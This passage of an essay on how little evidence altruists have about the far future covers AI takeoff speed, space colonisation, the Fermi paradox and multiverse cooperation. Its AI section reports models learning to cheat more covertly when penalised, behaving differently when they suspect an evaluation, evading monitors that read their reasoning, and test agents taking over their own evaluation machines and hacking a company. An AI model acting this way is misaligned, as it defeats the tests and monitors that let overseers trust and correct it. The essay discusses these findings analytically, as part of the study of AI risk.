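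There is more evidence about a related quantity, the speedup AI would have to give researchers' labour to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 5 times, and estimates that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies around 8. Anthropic had suggested about 40 times, roughly ten times the speedup it was then observing.

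Cotra's own estimate is about 10 times, and she gets there in three steps:

1. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. She widens this range to between 2 and 3.
2. Labour is only one of the two inputs to research, so it has to increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
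3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. After several months of it, researchers would need an even larger speedup just to maintain the new pace.

METR has since found that progress roughly doubled while Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If the staff were right, a figure of 40 is much too high. It could still be correct if something other than AI caused most of the acceleration, or if the staff underestimated their speedup by more than a factor of three, though people usually overestimate it. METR considers the staff's answers very weak evidence, so this is far from a precise test. Even so, an assumption about takeoff (the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence) could be checked against some data within months.

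The data are much less informative about r. When AI takes over work from people, research speeds up even if r is well below 1, just as it would if a company suddenly hired many more researchers. To learn r, you would need to see whether the pace keeps rising once there are no more people to replace. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings implies superintelligence within a year, but the extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

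### Learning from weaker systems

We would also need to know how the resulting systems would behave. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, though METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He is a prominent safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. These judgements are compatible because METR was assessing existing models, while Christiano is talking about future ones, and we have to extrapolate to learn anything about those from the models we have.

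**Behaviour may change with capability.** Christiano warns that when developers penalise a model for cheating, it sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If a developer then detects much less cheating, the model may have become honest, or it may have become good at hiding. The better the model is at hiding, the weaker this evidence of honesty. A weak model that can't hide much gives better evidence, but only about how weak models behave.

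Researchers can study the problem by letting a weak model stand in for humans and a stronger one for superintelligence. If the weak model can train the stronger one to do well at tasks the weak one gets wrong, people might be able to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic tried this in an experiment it published in April 2026. It compared the weak model's performance with the strong model's performance after training on correct answers, and measured how much of that gap a training method could close. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of it. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. The researchers could discover this because they had the correct answers, which they would not have if the strong model were a superintelligence working on a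 problem no human could solve.

**A model may act differently when it suspects a test.** *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently because of it. But suppose an untrustworthy model behaves well whenever it suspects a test and badly whenever it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, it has less than a 2% chance of getting through 100 independent tests without misbehaving. A clean record would then favour a trustworthy model, which always passes, by about 59 to 1. If the untrustworthy model suspects a test 99.9% of the time, the same record favours the trustworthy one by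 only 1.1 to 1.

The figure of 59 to 1 is also too generous, because the few cases that don't arouse suspicion may offer little opportunity to misbehave. Models may also suspect a test without writing it down. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on two new OpenAI models, Mowshowitz thinks Astra's predecessor already did this. He quotes OpenAI's findings that Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor, and that in some tests it is better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

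OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in ordinary use than in comparable tests. Test awareness therefore does not always make models look better than they are. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in ordinary use, so tests still help developers compare models, at least for behaviour that also shows up in ordinary use. Tests are less useful for a model that would misbehave only when it could get away with something large, because neither tests nor ordinary use offers that opportunity.

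**The first failure may be irreversible.** Grey and Segerie (2025) point out in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that people can't learn from an existential catastrophe and build better safeguards afterwards. People can learn from smaller failures, and a public database already lists over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Some are quite close to the failures people fear most. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their own evaluation and hacked the company Hugging Face. Christiano thinks the agents followed almost the same path as an attempted takeover would, except that they didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for a complete takeover.

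That near miss should make everyone take such failures more seriously. But it is much weaker evidence about whether more capable systems would have those missing motives, which is what people disagree about.

### Historical analogues

If we can't settle these questions by studying current systems, history might help. People most often compare superintelligence to the industrial revolution, human evolution and nuclear weapons.

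The industrial revolution is good evidence that a new technology can permanently change the pace of growth. For most of history, output per person hardly grew over a century. In industrial countries, it then grew by one or two per cent a year. In 1750, it would have been wrong to rule out rapid acceleration because growth had been steady for as long as anyone could remember. But industrialisation took generations, which gave people time to correct their mistakes. Britain appointed its first factory inspectors in 1833, about sixty years after the first water-powered cotton mills opened. Owners also needed workers, who could bargain and strike. Anthropic says "We do not have good intuitions for what this world would look like" about a world in which AI rapidly improves itself, because humans and the tools they build drive today's economy.

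Human evolution is a closer match for the relationship between a more capable kind of mind and a less capable one. Our brains are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but the survival of wild chimpanzees now depends largely on what humans decide. We also know from evolution that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another, because natural selection favoured reproduction and people invented contraception. Both are good reasons to take the danger seriously. But chimpanzees didn't design humans, test early versions of them or read their written reasoning. People do all of this with AI, and we can't learn from the comparison how much it helps. Freitas-Groff put humans into a reference class of invading species, but this doesn't solve the problem, because no species in the class had such control over its successor.

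The developers of nuclear weapons had to get an irreversible first trial right. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it couldn't. Nine years later, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb that exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force and spread fallout over inhabited islands. Its designers were some of the best physicists in the world and worked with a theory that everyone accepted, but they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a trained model will behave.

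Nuclear arms control is a common model for agreements to slow AI development. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rival states can verify each other's compliance, but notes that such arrangements took decades to build and that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The comparison shows what an agreement would need, but provides little basis for estimating whether governments would reach one in time.

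### Does the domain become accessible step by step?

People can now observe some things about the development of superintelligence that they could previously only speculate about, although DiGiovanni calls its dynamics empirically inaccessible. Companies now publish statistics about software that does AI research, which they previously didn't have. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. They made more than a billion decisions that month, and an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. This is far more repetition than fire commanders or neonatal nurses get. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides measurements of its researchers' use of AI agents, the experiments they run and the results.

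Predictions about AI can also be checked quickly. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate of the overall acceleration is well above that. Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress earlier, so people who judge the field by intuition have a clear reason to revise their expectations upward.

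If each generation of AI is only a little more capable than the last, researchers don't have to predict how a superintelligence will behave directly from today's models. They can study one generation, predict the next, find out where they were wrong, and repeat. They can also test some safety methods directly by training two copies of a model, one with the method and one without, and comparing how they behave. On this view, superintelligence is unprecedented in the way that the first heart transplant was, and people's intuitions about it will improve as they gain experience.

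This argument defeats any claim that nothing in the domain can be observed, but it works best if progress is slow. If r is 1.5, the tenth doubling in the table takes three weeks, which is hardly enough time to study one generation carefully before the next arrives. Researchers could hand the studies over to AI, but then they would need to trust that AI. The changes between generations would also have to remain small in the relevant respect. A model that becomes slightly better at recognising tests may go from mostly testable to hardly testable.

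The more serious difficulty is that, as with the 2022 tournament, forecasts of what will happen are little guide to which actions would help. Sarma and colleagues also make this point. People have become better at predicting what AI will be able to do, but this doesn't automatically make them better at predicting how a law, a donation or a publication will affect the outcome.

Anthropic, for example, decided to remove most of the important evidence from METR's report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the speedup might show other companies how to go faster. He calls the decision a tradeoff and thinks Anthropic chose correctly. A critic could accept every number in the unredacted report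 and still think publication would do more good, by convincing governments to act. To settle the disagreement, he and the critic would have to predict how rival companies and governments would respond, and how much that would matter once far more capable systems existed.

Institutions don't respond very predictably even now. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and a broad slowdown. President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while the heads of OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies could pace themselves safely. Two months later METR reported that Anthropic itself was progressing at twice its old speed. People can learn something from this about how institutions respond to a company's warning, but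 not about how the same institutions would respond to a disaster or to an AI system advising them.

Knowing more about the technology can even leave the value of an action as unclear as before. For example, a regulation might delay a careful company by three months and a careless rival not at all, just after both have completed the tenth doubling in the table. If r is 0.9, the careful company falls behind by about a quarter of a doubling. If r is 1.5, the rival gets through every remaining doubling that physics allows before the careful company starts again, so the delay does far more harm. But if the regulation delayed *both* companies by three months, those months would also be far more valuable with r at 1.5, because safety researchers would otherwise have almost no time left. Someone who knew r exactly would know how much depended on the regulation, but would still have to judge which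 companies would obey it and what the researchers would do with the time.

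## Civilisation after space colonisation

If people get through the arrival of superintelligence, most of what impartial altruists care about will happen afterwards, on worlds nobody has visited. Physicists can answer many of the physical questions about settling those worlds before anyone tries it, such as how far settlers could travel and how much energy they would need. But whether a settled universe would be good or bad depends mostly on social questions, such as what the settlers would value and whether they would fight.

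### How far calculation reaches

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send a probe to every galaxy it could ever reach from here. Their plan starts with machines mining Mercury and turning it into solar collectors that orbit the Sun. Each collector supplies energy for making more, so the work speeds up exponentially. Starting from one square kilometre of solar panels, the machines would use up the planet in about 31 years.

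The collectors then power launchers that fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a machine that can copy itself from raw material it finds on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that this machine weighs 30 grams, since an acorn weighing one gram can build an oak. Their cautious upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of a design from 1980. The probe also needs fuel to slow down at its destination, which limits its speed.

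| Rocket used for slowing down | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the energy (30-gram machine) | Time to collect the energy (500-tonne machine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Nobody has built any of this, but the calculation is still informative. Even if the machine is 17 million times heavier than hoped, the project would take only thousands of years, which is very little on a cosmic scale.

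Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as their weakest assumptions. At 99% of light speed, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe, so their plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy to be fairly sure that one arrives. The number needed grows exponentially with dust density. With ten times as much dust, it would take about 700 trillion probes to get one to the most distant galaxies.

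The number of galaxies within reach also depends on dark energy, which makes the universe expand ever faster. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that its density never changes. But *ΛCDM* (2025) describes fairly strong evidence that it does change, from a survey of more than 20 million galaxies combined with other data. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, conclude that dark energy is decaying, and in one model they tested, the universe would probably enter a state that may end in collapse. Settlers could reach more galaxies if dark energy fades, but they would have much less time to use them if the universe collapses. Astronomers are still collecting data, so the physical estimates should improve.

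We can even use physics to work out part of what we lose by waiting. On the standard picture, light that leaves Earth today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light years away, and this limit shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume within reach therefore falls by about one part in five billion a year, so a century's delay puts about one galaxy in 50 million out of reach. If the aim is for people to settle as many galaxies as possible, that delay is worth accepting even if it raises their chance of success by only a thousandth of a percentage point. But we can't calculate whether a delay would raise or lower that chance.

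### Feedback at the speed of light

At the speed of present spacecraft, reaching the nearest star beyond the Sun would take about 100,000 years, according to *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025). Fusion rockets could in theory reach 12% of light speed and get there in about 35 years. News of the arrival would take another four years to reach Earth. Someone who launched such a probe at 25 would therefore be 64 before getting any feedback from the destination, and it would cover only the arrival.

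The effects of an action can't travel faster than light, and neither can news of them. If something you do today makes a difference 1,000 light years away, nobody here can find out for at least 2,000 years. If settlers carry the effect there at a tenth of light speed, the wait is 11,000 years. In a 40-year career, you could get feedback only from places within 20 light years, a region with roughly a hundred of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars.

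DiGiovanni considers the possibility that AI will lock in important features of the future within five to ten years, so we may have only that long to make decisions about it. Nobody will be living at Alpha Centauri by then, and it is the only other star system that a signal could reach and return from in ten years.

If the universe keeps expanding ever faster, light leaving Earth today can reach only galaxies within a certain distance, however long it travels. A message and its reply together can't travel farther than that, so a reply can come only from galaxies less than half that distance away, which fill an eighth of the volume. Even if settlers could travel at light speed, people on Earth would never hear from seven-eighths of the galaxies the settlers could reach.

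Reiss (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, suggests that a whole civilisation could shorten the wait by moving into orbit close to the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, where time would pass 10,000 times more slowly than for people far away. A delay of 2,000 years would then feel like about ten weeks. This might make a galactic civilisation easier to run, but it can't help people who have to make decisions on Earth this decade.

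### What the settlers would want

Armstrong and Sandberg suggest several motives for expanding. Some groups might want to fill the universe with happy beings, and others might want to escape a government they hate. The government might send probes ahead to stop them. A civilisation might also take galaxies it has no use for because it fears what rivals would do with them.

So two civilisations could send identical probes along identical routes and match on every number in the table, even if one filled every galaxy with life and the other left them all empty and under guard.

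*A Less Terrifying Universe?* questions whether civilisations would have enough reason to expand, given the costs and risks. Armstrong and Sandberg answer that this would have to be true of every group in every civilisation capable of expanding, since one exception is enough for expansion to happen. This is a good argument that some group would expand, but that group could be saintly or fanatical.

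In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman used economic reasoning to ask whether good values would survive competition. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding at the same time from neighbouring stars. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with people who lead rich and happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. You might expect the Locusts to win because they spend nothing on anyone's happiness, but Shulman argued that they would have almost no advantage:

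1. The Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed, and start creating happy lives once there is nothing left to claim.
2. The instructions to do this would take up a tiny part of a probe's memory, and might slow it down by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.
3. In an endless universe even this disadvantage would eventually add up, but the expansion of space ends the race after a few billion light years.
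4. Computers can compare copies of the instructions and correct errors, so the Eudaimonians wouldn't gradually evolve into Locusts.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another commenter pointed out that settlers would also need to defend their territory with few resources, and that somebody would have to pay for the probes.

Hanson had earlier argued that settlers would evolve towards expanding quickly and wasting whatever they left behind. Armstrong and Sandberg note that his model has settlers hopping from star to star, so selection acts over many generations. If probes fly straight to their targets, two or three generations can reach nearly every star. The strength of selection therefore depends partly on physical facts about rockets and dust. But a settlement could change its values many times in the billions of years after its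 probe arrives.

Shulman's argument removes one reason for pessimism, because it shows how good values could survive competition. But it gives no evidence about how likely the people who launch the first probes are to have good values.

If early arrangements do last, people may have reason to agree on some of them before anyone leaves. A guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, said that humanity will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, and might first want to work out what should be true for all its descendants. This is plausible, but settlers would also carry any mistake in the agreement with them.

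### Islands, empires and seeds

People most often compare space colonisation with the Polynesian voyages, the European empires and the spread of plants and animals.

Polynesian navigators took small groups across thousands of kilometres of ocean, and some of their settlements had no outside contact for centuries. Around 1500, people from New Zealand settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres to the east, and became the Moriori. According to Moriori tradition, a leader called Nunuku banned killing, and his people kept the ban for centuries. In 1835 about 900 Māori arrived from New Zealand. The Moriori met and decided to keep Nunuku's law. The newcomers killed many of them and enslaved the rest.

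An optimist could conclude from this that a founding rule can last for centuries, and a pessimist that values diverge quickly, since the two peoples had the same ancestors, or that peaceful settlers lose to violent ones. Space colonisation might go better or worse than this. Settlers could carry exact copies of their founders' instructions, which the Moriori could not, and galaxies may end up too far apart for invaders ever to cross between them.

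European empires claimed land partly to keep it from their rivals, much as Armstrong and Sandberg expect civilisations to claim galaxies. News also travelled slowly in the age of empires. British and American soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans two weeks after their negotiators had signed a peace treaty in Europe. Spain lost its colonies on the American mainland after about three centuries, which suggests that distant settlements escape control. But most people there still speak Spanish, so the founders' influence lasted much longer than their power. The comparison is weakest on motives, because the empires seized inhabited land and shipped its wealth home, whereas galaxies may be uninhabited and shipping anything home from them would take millions of years.

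People also draw opposite lessons from biology. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that species, cultures and organisations tend to spread into empty territory whenever they can, and that selection favours the ones that do, whatever individuals want. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that intelligent civilisations can't sustain exponential growth. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) predicts that self-replicating probes would multiply as fast as they could, like species that rely on rapid breeding, because a solar system contains far more material than a probe needs to copy itself. But natural selection requires variation between copies, and a probe's designers could prevent most of it.

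Like Miller's precedents for AI disasters, these cases can reveal mechanisms that settlers might face, but not how often each would win.

### The empty sky

If other civilisations had already expanded through space, their histories would provide some of the missing cases. Astronomers have found no sign of any. Many people find this puzzling because life could have begun around so many stars, and the puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox.

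Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle of why we see no other civilisations comes from false precision. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying the number of stars by a series of fractions, such as the share of planets where life begins, with a single best guess for each. In a simplified example, each of nine fractions could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If you use the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine, one star in a billion has a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if you draw each fraction at random from its range and repeat this many times, about 21% of the galaxies are empty, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

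Using their own ranges for the real quantities, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone in the Milky Way at 52%, and in the whole observable universe at 38%. The lack of any sign of other civilisations raises these figures, but how much depends on what you think astronomers would have seen if there were any. The figures hardly change if you count only the lack of radio signals from nearby stars, but they rise to 99.6% and 85% if you assume that an expanding civilisation would have reached us by now.

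How often life begins is by far the most uncertain quantity, and Sandberg and colleagues give it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The lack of visible alien civilisations is therefore mainly evidence that life is rare, and only weak evidence that civilisations destroy themselves. This holds as long as our uncertainty about the steps before civilisation covers at least seven orders of magnitude. Admitting ignorance can thus change the answer, though DiGiovanni could still object that the choice of 50 is itself a judgement call.

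Hanson and colleagues explain the empty sky very differently. They assume that evolution had to complete several very unlikely "hard steps" to produce beings like us. If there are n steps, the chance of completing them all by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around stars that last much longer than the Sun, and humans seem to have arrived surprisingly early. Hanson and colleagues suggest this is because expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe, leaving no unoccupied space where later ones could evolve.

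"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that civilisations expanding through space already control 40–50% of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. We can't see them because they expand at more than half the speed of light. They would follow close behind the light from their territory, so anyone could see them coming for only a short period.

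In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose that there were no hard steps. On their account, complex life appeared late because the Earth's environment took billions of years to become suitable for it. They don't claim to have disproved the older model, but if they are right, Hanson and colleagues lose much of their reason for believing in these aliens.

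Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, leaves out hard steps and asks how rare expansion must be. If one galaxy in a million had ever launched self-copying probes at a tenth of light speed, the probes would have filled half the universe by now. At nearly light speed, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Either such launches are extremely rare or we live in one of the remaining gaps. Which is more likely depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is disputed. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, find that if Earth's timeline is typical, we should expect not to have made contact.

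These quantities remain open:

| Quantity | What researchers assume or estimate |
|---|---|
| How often life begins | Sandberg and colleagues leave it open over many tens of orders of magnitude. |
| Number of hard steps | Hanson and colleagues cite estimates of about 3 to 9, while Mills and colleagues propose none. |
| Share of civilisations that expand | There is no direct evidence. |
| Speed of expansion | Kipping considers speeds from a tenth of light speed upwards, and Hanson and colleagues infer more than half. |
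| Whether we would notice | Hanson and colleagues mostly assume that we would. |

Astronomers searched 100,000 galaxies for unusual amounts of waste heat and found none where a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. But *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that expansion may be quiet, and Armstrong and Sandberg think that taking over the cosmos discreetly would be only slightly harder than doing it openly.

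Which explanation is right matters a lot for altruists. Suppose a donation slightly reduces the risk of human extinction. If we are alone and go extinct, the galaxies our descendants would have settled will stay empty. If Hanson and colleagues are right, aliens will eventually fill those galaxies instead, so the donation is good for the far future only if our descendants would use them better than the aliens would. The empty sky is weak evidence about which situation we are in. If aliens expand at nearly light speed, we would probably see no sign of them whether or not they exist, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

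Finding a quiet civilisation nearby would be much more informative. On Hanson and colleagues' middle estimate, we should expect another quiet civilisation to be active in our galaxy today only if fewer than one in ten million civilisations expand. A single radio signal would therefore suggest that something nearly always stops them from expanding, or that the model is wrong. It would be evidence about a social question, but it wouldn't show whether the civilisations that do expand make the universe better. None of these models includes what settlers value, and Hanson and colleagues deliberately leave open whether civilisations that meet would fight or respect each other's borders.

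### Do limits on travel limit what we are unaware of?

An essay submitted to the 2026 competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument tries to get round these social questions using physics. It compares clusters of galaxies to islands that are drifting apart, with light speed as the speed limit for boats. By the author's rough estimate, we could still reach about 10 million clusters today, but in 100 billion years we won't be able to reach any. The argument is conditional on travel between clusters being possible, and it has four steps:

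- **There are only four possible states.** Either no life exists, or life exists but can't travel between clusters, or it can but hasn't yet spread beyond the reach of a single signal, or it has spread.
- **Nearly all the value is in the last state.** A civilisation that spreads has millions of clusters to live in for an almost unimaginably long time, and one that stays at home has a single cluster.
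- **Settlers can guarantee that this value is positive.** They could fill each cluster with contented pigs, looked after by simple machines that copy themselves only when several of them agree that their programs are identical. The author expects settlers to do much better than this and intends it only as a minimum.
- **So we need to ask only two questions.** Does an action change the chance that civilisation spreads, and does it change what the settlers make permanent?

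The essay concludes that we can compare two actions if they differ in only one of these respects. It assumes a form of utilitarianism that adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, and acknowledges that other moral views could reverse the result. It also leaves out acausal interaction with distant civilisations.

The last step improves on trying to trace every consequence of an action. If the physics is right, an effect we have never thought of can dominate the total only by changing whether civilisation spreads or what it makes permanent. But both depend on people and AI systems, and "civilisation spreads" describes the future as coarsely as "AI takes over".

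The third step is the weakest. The argument establishes at most that settlers *could* guarantee a good outcome, but the conclusion requires that they *would*, at least on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of civilisations that spread create a future worth +1, and the other 10% create one worth −20. The average is −1.1, even though all of them could have chosen the pigs. The machines that keep the pigs happy could also sustain a cruel arrangement. Physics therefore limits how much is at stake but doesn't determine whether spreading is good.

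The physics is also less certain than the author suggests. The plan relies partly on clusters drifting too far apart for their inhabitants to attack each other. That may never happen if dark energy fades, and if the universe collapses, nothing in it will be permanent.

Even if we grant all this, few real actions change only one thing. An AI regulation might make it less likely that anyone launches probes, but more likely that humans rather than AI systems decide what any probes do. The author accepts that the comparison could go either way in such cases and makes no claim about them.

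## Other universes

The argument about galaxy clusters leaves out everyone who lives too far away for any signal from here to reach them. They may far outnumber all the people who will ever live in the galaxies we could settle.

### Four kinds of universe

"Another universe" can mean more of the same space. Light has had only a finite time to travel since the Big Bang, so we can see only a finite region, and space probably continues well beyond it. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) cites the physicist Max Tegmark's view that space is infinite in the simplest and most popular cosmological model. If space is infinite and conditions are much the same everywhere, then anything that could happen by chance does happen somewhere, so near copies of you exist. Astronomers can measure how uniform the visible region is, but they can't observe whether the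 uniformity continues beyond it.

"Another universe" can also mean a bubble. Cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a burst of extremely fast expansion. In a version called eternal inflation, most of space never stops inflating, but bubbles form where inflation ends. From the inside, each bubble looks like a universe, possibly with its own particles and forces, and ours would be one of them. A neighbouring bubble may have hit ours long ago and left a mark that astronomers can look for.

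According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. In informal polls, anywhere from 10% to 50% of physicists have supported this interpretation. Branches could in principle merge again and affect each other, but *Beyond Falsifiability* (Carroll, 2018) points out that we would probably have to wait much longer than the age of the universe to see this happen.

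Tegmark has also proposed that every mathematical structure exists in the same sense as our universe. Whatever we observe, some structure contains it, so it is hard to see what could count as evidence against the idea. The idea would also be a problem for altruists because, as Oesterheld notes, if everything possible happens somewhere whatever we do, no action seems better than any other.

### Searching for a collision

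The cosmic microwave background is light left over from the early universe, and it has nearly the same temperature in every direction. If another bubble universe hit ours, the collision should have left a disk in this light, slightly warmer or cooler than its surroundings and perhaps with a sharp edge.

Feeney, Johnson and colleagues made the first search for signs of collisions with other universes, using seven years of data from the WMAP satellite (*First Observational Tests of Eternal Inflation*, 2010). They masked the Milky Way and other bright sources, which left about 71% of the sky. Their program picked out unusual patches, looked for circular edges, and compared how well a collision and ordinary random variation explained each patch. They first tested it on a simulated sky without collisions, and it produced ten false alarms.

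The search found 15 candidates in the real sky. The researchers discarded four that overlapped the masked area, and none of the other 11 had a clear circular edge. For each of the 11, the data favoured random variation over a collision by at least 45 to 1. Four of the 11 looked more like collisions than the false alarms had, which is one reason the researchers wanted better data.

A search of part of the sky showed, with 68% confidence, that the average number of detectable collisions with other universes on the whole sky is below 1.6. This limit is weak because, even if the average were 1.6, there would be no detectable collisions in the searched part about a third of the time.

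Osborne, Senatore and Smith (2013), in *Collisions with other Universes*, searched the same satellite's data for collisions with a more powerful method and again found none. They also simulated 5,000 skies without collisions, and nearly half looked more like a sky with a collision than the real sky does. They expected the newer Planck satellite to help the search for collisions that leave a sharp edge. More precise temperature measurements are unlikely to help with other collisions, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only one sky to observe.

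How much we learn from finding no collisions depends on how many detectable ones we should have expected. The expected number depends on how often bubbles form and how long our own bubble kept inflating, because inflation stretches and weakens any mark a collision leaves. Feeney and colleagues had no theory that determined these quantities. If a version of eternal inflation predicts an average of five detectable collisions, the chance of finding none in 71% of the sky is only 3%. If it predicts an average of 0.01, the chance is 99.3%, so finding none favours a world without other bubbles over this version by a likelihood ratio of only 1.007. The searches are therefore evidence against a multiverse whose bubbles often leave strong marks on each other, but hardly any evidence against one whose bubbles rarely meet.

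A clear disk-shaped pattern in the cosmic microwave background would have been one of the great discoveries in physics. It would have given cosmologists direct evidence of eternal inflation and a strong hint that there are many other universes, but no information about whether anyone lives in them or what any inhabitants want.

### Inferring what nobody can observe

Most of the case for other universes comes from theories that physicists take seriously for other reasons. Critics such as the cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk object that this isn't enough. According to Carroll, the critics think science should explain what we observe, and they worry that the multiverse lets physicists speculate without any test. In the strongest form of this view, a claim that no observation could refute isn't science.

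Carroll replies that scientists have never really judged theories this way. When the outer planets strayed from their predicted paths, astronomers kept Newton's theory, proposed another planet, and found Neptune. They also proposed another planet when Mercury strayed, but this time Newton's theory was wrong. Carroll thinks scientists look for the best overall explanation of what they observe, and that this explanation may include places nobody can observe.

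Physicists find it hard to explain why there is so little dark energy. Steven Weinberg suggested an answer that works if the amount varies from one universe to another. Most universes would then have too much for galaxies to form, and anyone who asks why there is so little must live in one of the exceptions.

*Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) adds that the multiverse is a prediction of theories that physicists can test in other ways, not a theory in its own right. Physicists already accept predictions about places from which nobody could return. *Multiverse Scenarios in Cosmology* (2010) sets a stricter standard, that we should accept a multiverse only if it has empirical support and belongs to a well-confirmed theory. The WMAP searches do not help eternal inflation meet that standard.

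The philosopher Richard Dawid argues that a theory can also gain support when many capable physicists have looked hard for an alternative and found none, because this is some evidence that few alternatives exist. This is a reasonable argument about unawareness, but it doesn't carry over to the altruist's problem. Very few people have ever looked for considerations that bear on how we should treat civilisations in other universes, so their failure to think of more is weak evidence that there are no more.

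I think Carroll is right that a claim can be true and worth assigning a probability to even if nobody can test it, and altruists need a probability more than a ruling on what counts as science. But he also holds that the probability depends partly on how plausible the theory seemed before the evidence. If we can't get any more evidence, we can't correct a bad initial judgement.

For some altruists, the exact probability that there is a vast universe full of agents like us hardly matters. Oesterheld argues that even if they think the probability is only 50%, their choices matter much more if that universe exists, so they should mostly act as though it does. Someone who cares about *average* welfare should mostly act as though it doesn't, since one planet can barely affect the average of a vast multiverse.

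Even if a physicist proved that space is infinite, and we could conclude that almost every possible kind of civilisation exists somewhere, we would still need to know how common each kind is to decide anything.

### Cooperating with a copy

The existence of other universes would not affect most decisions if our choices had no connection with what happens there. The proposed connection is easiest to see in a small game.

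Suppose a researcher puts you and a near-identical copy of you in separate rooms. Each of you can either take $1 or have the researcher give $3 to the other. You play once, you never meet, and you each care only about your own winnings.

| | Your copy gives | Your copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| **You give** | You get $3 | You get $0 |
| **You take** | You get $4 | You get $1 |

Whatever your copy does, you get $1 more by taking. Under causal decision theory, only what your choice brings about matters, so you should take. But your copy reasons as you do, so it will almost certainly make the same choice, which gets you $1 if you both take and $3 if you both give. Under evidential decision theory, your choice counts as evidence about the rest of the world, so you should give. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named this kind of cooperation "superrationality".

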